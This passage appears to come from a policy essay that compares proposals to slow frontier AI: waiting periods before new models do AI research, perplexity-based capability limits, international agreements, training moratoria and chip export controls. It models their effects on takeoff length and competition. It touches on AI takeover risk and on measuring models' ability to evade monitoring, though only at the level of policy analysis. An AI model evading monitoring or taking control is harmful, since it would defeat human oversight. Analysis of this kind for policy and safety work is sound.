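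Evidence about public reactions is also mixed. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 support the view that people respond to warnings, but both were short, which is consistent with the worry about habituation. The incidents that caused them were only about two months apart, so they show little about how people would react to ten years of minor failures.

People also mean different things by risk. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) treats catastrophic misuse, loss of control to AI and the concentration of power as separate kinds of disaster. More projects might prevent a few people from taking power but make it easier for criminals to get dangerous AI. Greenblatt's estimates cover only takeover by AI, so a plan with a lower estimate could still be worse in other ways.

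Forethought found a similar conflict when it compared arrival dates. It estimated that, if people avoid an AI takeover, the future would be 30% to 50% more valuable if full automation of AI research came by 2035 than if it came by the end of 2027. It estimated that waiting until 2045 would be worse than either. An early date makes it more likely that a few people seize power, and a late one gives authoritarian governments more influence. These estimates include the effect of takeoff speed, because Forethought expects takeoff to be slower if it starts later. Someone less worried about authoritarian governments could accept the rest of the reasoning and prefer 2045.

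People can agree about the risk of each path and still disagree about which to take. Bostrom (2026) considers the interests of people who already exist, many of whom might die of other causes before superintelligence could help them. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. On many of his assumptions, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations could accept the same probabilities and want to wait much longer, since a small reduction in the risk of extinction would protect far more people than the delay would harm.

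## What proposals to slow AI would change

Under Bostrom's assumptions, the best course is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly. Other proposals to slow AI would delay human-level AI, lengthen the takeoff, limit how much each model improves on the last, or hold back one country's developers.

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published by employees of the leading AI companies in July 2026, leaves this choice open. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counts 1,224 signatories and notes that they asked for preparation, not a slowdown now. The letter would therefore change none of the five variables until somebody used the tools.

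The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, regardless of what the other does, even if both would prefer that everyone stopped.

The US government had already held up some models by then. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Such a delay barely lengthens the takeoff if the company can still use the model in its own research, and mainly makes progress look jumpier to outsiders.

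### A wait before each model builds the next

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In November, he outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. According to the passage Lifland quotes, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a government agency could extend the wait.

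If there are four generations of models between human-level AI and superintelligence, the waits add up to between 240 and 360 days. Safety researchers would have all of that time to test models before those models did any research. But superintelligence would be delayed by less than that, because the company would continue its research with the previous model.

Suppose each new model makes research twice as fast as the last one. During a 60-day wait, the old model does as much research as the new one would in 30 days, so the wait delays progress by 30 days. Four waits would delay superintelligence by 120 days, or by 180 days if each lasted 90. If each new model makes research only 1.25 times as fast, the total delay would be 48 to 72 days.

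Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reached a similar figure with the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. In their model runs, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. His estimate assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. Judging by these medians, roughly half of the four-month delay would come before AI research is fully automated, and the other half would lengthen the takeoff that follows.

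A fixed wait before a new AI can be used for research slows a fast takeoff more than a slow one. In a simple model of self-improvement, AI improves at a rate proportional to the ability of the AI doing the research. With a 60-day wait, that AI is always 60 days old, which puts it further behind the newest AI when progress is faster.

| Time for AI's ability to double without a wait | Time with a 60-day wait | Increase |
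|---|---|---|
| 360 days | 400 days | 11% |
| 60 days | 94 days | 56% |
| 15 days | 41 days | 175% |

This fits Amodei's description of the wait, which Gould and Bostock quote, as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". The wait would have little effect while AI improves slowly and much more if progress began to accelerate uncontrollably.

Even so, it would fall well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. The 60-day wait gives about 2.1 days of delay for each day of waiting, and the 14-day wait gives 2.6, so longer waits seem to bring diminishing returns. Even if the ratio held at 2.1, delaying superintelligence by a year would take waits of nearly six months. The AI Futures Project has suggested allowing only models at least nine months old to help with AI research.

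The rule would also need to specify which models it covers. If it covered only models much better than the last, a company could avoid it by training a series of slightly better ones. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small improvements add up. The company would file a digital fingerprint of each version with an auditor, and the wait would start from that filing.

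### Waiting alone and waiting together

A company loses its lead by waiting only if its rivals don't have to wait too. Suppose the leader is two months ahead and each generation doubles the speed of research. If only the leader waits 60 days before using each new generation, it loses 30 days each time, because it works at half speed during the wait. Its rival catches up after two generations and is two months ahead after four. If both companies wait, both lose 120 days over the four generations, so the leader gains time for testing and still has its two-month lead to use if it finds a serious fault.

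Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait whether or not its rivals do the same. On the same assumptions, this would delay it by 28 days over four generations, which is nearly all of a one-month lead.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) multiplies 14 days by six generations to get a total delay of 84 days, generously assuming that research stops completely during each wait. Häggström also criticises Amodei for refusing to adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that competitors will follow. In Häggström's view, a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so.

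That argument is strongest if a company's example would persuade others to stop, which is part of what Häggström hopes for. Otherwise, a leader that waits alone may let a less careful company build superintelligence first. Amodei says Anthropic can do more to improve other companies' practices when it is ahead, but accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company can set an example from second place too, and that racing for the lead encourages others to race.

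A law that covered only American companies would protect their leads over each other but not over China. If the American companies lost four months, Chinese developers who are a few months behind might catch up, despite having much less computing power. Lifland argues for an international agreement largely because of this limit. Amodei seems more hopeful that domestic measures could make the risks very small.

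A waiting period for all companies could also change who leads if it applied only to models that advance the frontier. A company just behind the leader could use each of its new models immediately and would catch up while the leader waited.

### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

Amodei's proposal specifies how long companies should wait, while OpenAI's specifies what they must show before making AI more capable. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing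 each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

Limits like these could make the steps in capability smaller, the takeoff longer, or both, depending on how far apart the limits are and how long companies take to qualify for the next one. Suppose superintelligence is 100 points above human level on some index and, as in the earlier example, safety fixes carry over to models up to 20 points better.

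| Distance between limits | Time spent at each limit | Total waiting time | Do fixes carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | None | None | Yes |
| 20 points | 1 year | 5 years | Yes |
| 50 points | 1 year | 2 years | No |

In the first row, companies prepare safeguards before they reach each limit. The limits stop them from taking large steps but don't lengthen the takeoff. In the last row, the takeoff is two years longer, but each step is still too big for existing fixes.

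Limits also affect competition differently from fixed waits. If the leader has to stay at a limit for six months, a rival six months behind can catch up. If each new model requires a fixed wait, the rival would have to wait too, so it would remain six months behind.

But companies might not all leave a limit together. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes a version of the idea that he attributes to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Each company would promise not to cross a common limit until its own ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. The company with the best safety research would pass the limit first, so safety work would help it compete. Companies would also have a strong reason to claim that they had reached the milestone, so it would be important who checks those claims.

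OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. The writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That would be true if companies could raise a limit whenever they got close to it, but even a movable limit could hold them back for years if they had to meet a fixed safety standard before raising it.

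### What perplexity measures

OpenAI suggests using perplexity to set the limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers.

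overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists Pachocki's figures. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70.

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, but it measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It does not measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, which teaches them to solve scientific problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, includes examples from the reply.

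| OpenAI model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.90 would have allowed o3 and blocked GPT-4.5, which scored 12 points lower than o3. It would also have allowed the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3. Perplexity limits would therefore be a poor way to keep steps small.

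Proposals to slow AI might still make the takeoff longer. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' private models behaved the same way, fixing perplexity throughout a two-year takeoff would stretch it to about 3.8 years, with a range of 2.7 to 5.7. Ivanov cautions that the result may not carry over, especially if a limit pushed companies to put more effort into other kinds of training.

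According to oaoage, Kaplan worries about that shift too, because relying more on reinforcement learning could make AI more dangerous. Companies could also change their loss figures by adjusting the training data or the format of the test. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how quickly two companies are improving but can't tell which has the lower loss. Kaplan would combine several measures, including general ability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

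Others think perplexity is at least a better measure than computing power. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who is unsure that perplexity is the right measure but points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Under a fixed cap on computing power, models could keep improving as efficiency improved. Perplexity would show any of those improvements that made models better at predicting text.

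Publishing the figures may also affect the race because, as Pachocki acknowledges, they give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that is barely ahead takes fewer precautions when such information is available, unless an agreement stops its rivals from rushing past it.

### A decade under an agreement

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* goes much further. It recommends Plan A, a verified agreement between the United States and China to develop AI more slowly and openly, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Many companies and countries would share in the technology. Greenblatt also uses the name Plan A, but for a level of international effort whose risks he estimates.

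The AI Futures plan combines a long takeoff, many developers and little racing. Writers who use "slow" to mean both long and competitive have no name for this combination. It needs one because safety time depends on how much developers race as well as on how long the takeoff lasts. If developers spend 5% of their effort on safety, as in the crowded field described earlier, a ten-year takeoff gives six months of safety time. If an agreement lets them raise that share to 30%, the same takeoff gives three years.

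Verification has to work quickly, because cheating becomes more rewarding as everyone else slows down. Suppose an agreement between two countries cuts progress to a tenth of its usual speed, and one secretly works at full speed. After three months, the cheater has done as much work as the agreement allows in thirty months. If the other country then discovers the cheating and returns to full speed, it is 2.7 months of full-speed work behind. If it discovers the cheating only after a year, it is nearly eleven months behind, and the cheater may already have superintelligence.

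Lifland would start with a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try to negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while trying to slow China down. The plan therefore depends less on reaching an agreement, but the early pause would use up some of the American lead before anyone knew whether China would agree.

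Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first and that AI's benefits are very large. A verified agreement would partly address his concern about authoritarian states, since China would slow down too. It would do less for people who need the benefits soon.

Wolajacy expects a pause to end the investment boom, and objects that never building superintelligence would be worse than taking a moderate risk of extinction now. This objection applies most clearly to a complete stop. Under Plan A, developers could keep selling better AI every year, but investors who had paid for data centres in the hope of superintelligence by 2030 might still stop investing. That would slow AI further and make it harder for governments to control how long the takeoff lasts.

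An agreement can remove the pressure to race without limiting who can misuse AI. Plan A would therefore also require strict control of the most capable models, even while many countries shared the benefits.

### Stopping large training runs

The effect of a moratorium on large training runs depends on what developers may do in the meantime. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training its next model is a small example. Lifland estimates that it will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. By the same modelling, keeping up a 14-day wait throughout takeoff would put them off for longer.

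A longer moratorium would have a larger effect, since researchers eventually need new models to test their ideas. But if researchers kept improving algorithms and companies kept buying chips, an overhang would build up. Annawang's proposal lets training continue during the wait partly to avoid this. Stopping training would also encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing.

A moratorium on training larger models would delay human-level AI, but the takeoff afterwards might be shorter and begin with a larger jump. Companies behind the leader could also catch up to the largest model the rules allowed. Someone who wants more years before human-level AI would therefore support the moratorium, while someone who wants smaller steps or fewer competitors could oppose it.

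A pause that also covers research would avoid some of these problems. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. Such a pause has no fixed end date, so it would not automatically release a stock of unused chips and methods on a particular day. But covering research would make a pause harder to enforce, because inspectors can spot an enormous training run more easily than a small team testing a new algorithm.

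### Slowing one country

Chip export controls slow a rival without slowing the leader. Amodei wants the United States to keep these controls while working with China on AI safety. He also backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which are intended to restrain China.

Controls could give American companies room to wait. If China were six months behind and controls added three months to the gap, they could lose four months by waiting and still be five months ahead. Without the controls, the same wait would leave them two months ahead. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

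But controls add time for safety work only if the companies or their government are willing to use the longer lead for it. If they use the lead to get further ahead, the controls make a unipolar outcome more likely. The controls could also make an agreement harder to reach by convincing China that the United States wants to win. However, the United States could offer to relax them in return for Chinese cooperation.

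The table gives the most likely effect of each proposal if developers obey it. "Arrival date" means the arrival of human-level AI.

| Proposal | Duration | Arrival date | Size of jumps | Number of leaders | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-to-90-day wait for all companies | Months longer | About two months later | Little change | Little change | Kept |
| 14-day wait by one company | Slightly longer for that company | Little change | Little change | May rise if the leader waits | Spent |
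| Evolving capability limits | Longer if safeguards take time | Later if a limit is below human level | Smaller if the measure is good | Rises as others catch up | Falls, but companies need less |
| AI 2040's Plan A | Up to about ten years longer | Depends on when the slowdown starts | Probably smaller | Rises | Companies need less while the deal holds |
| Moratorium on large training runs | Possibly shorter afterwards | Later | Probably larger afterwards | May rise | Falls as others catch up |
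| Chip export controls | Little change for the leader | Little change | Little change | May fall | Rises if the leader will use it |
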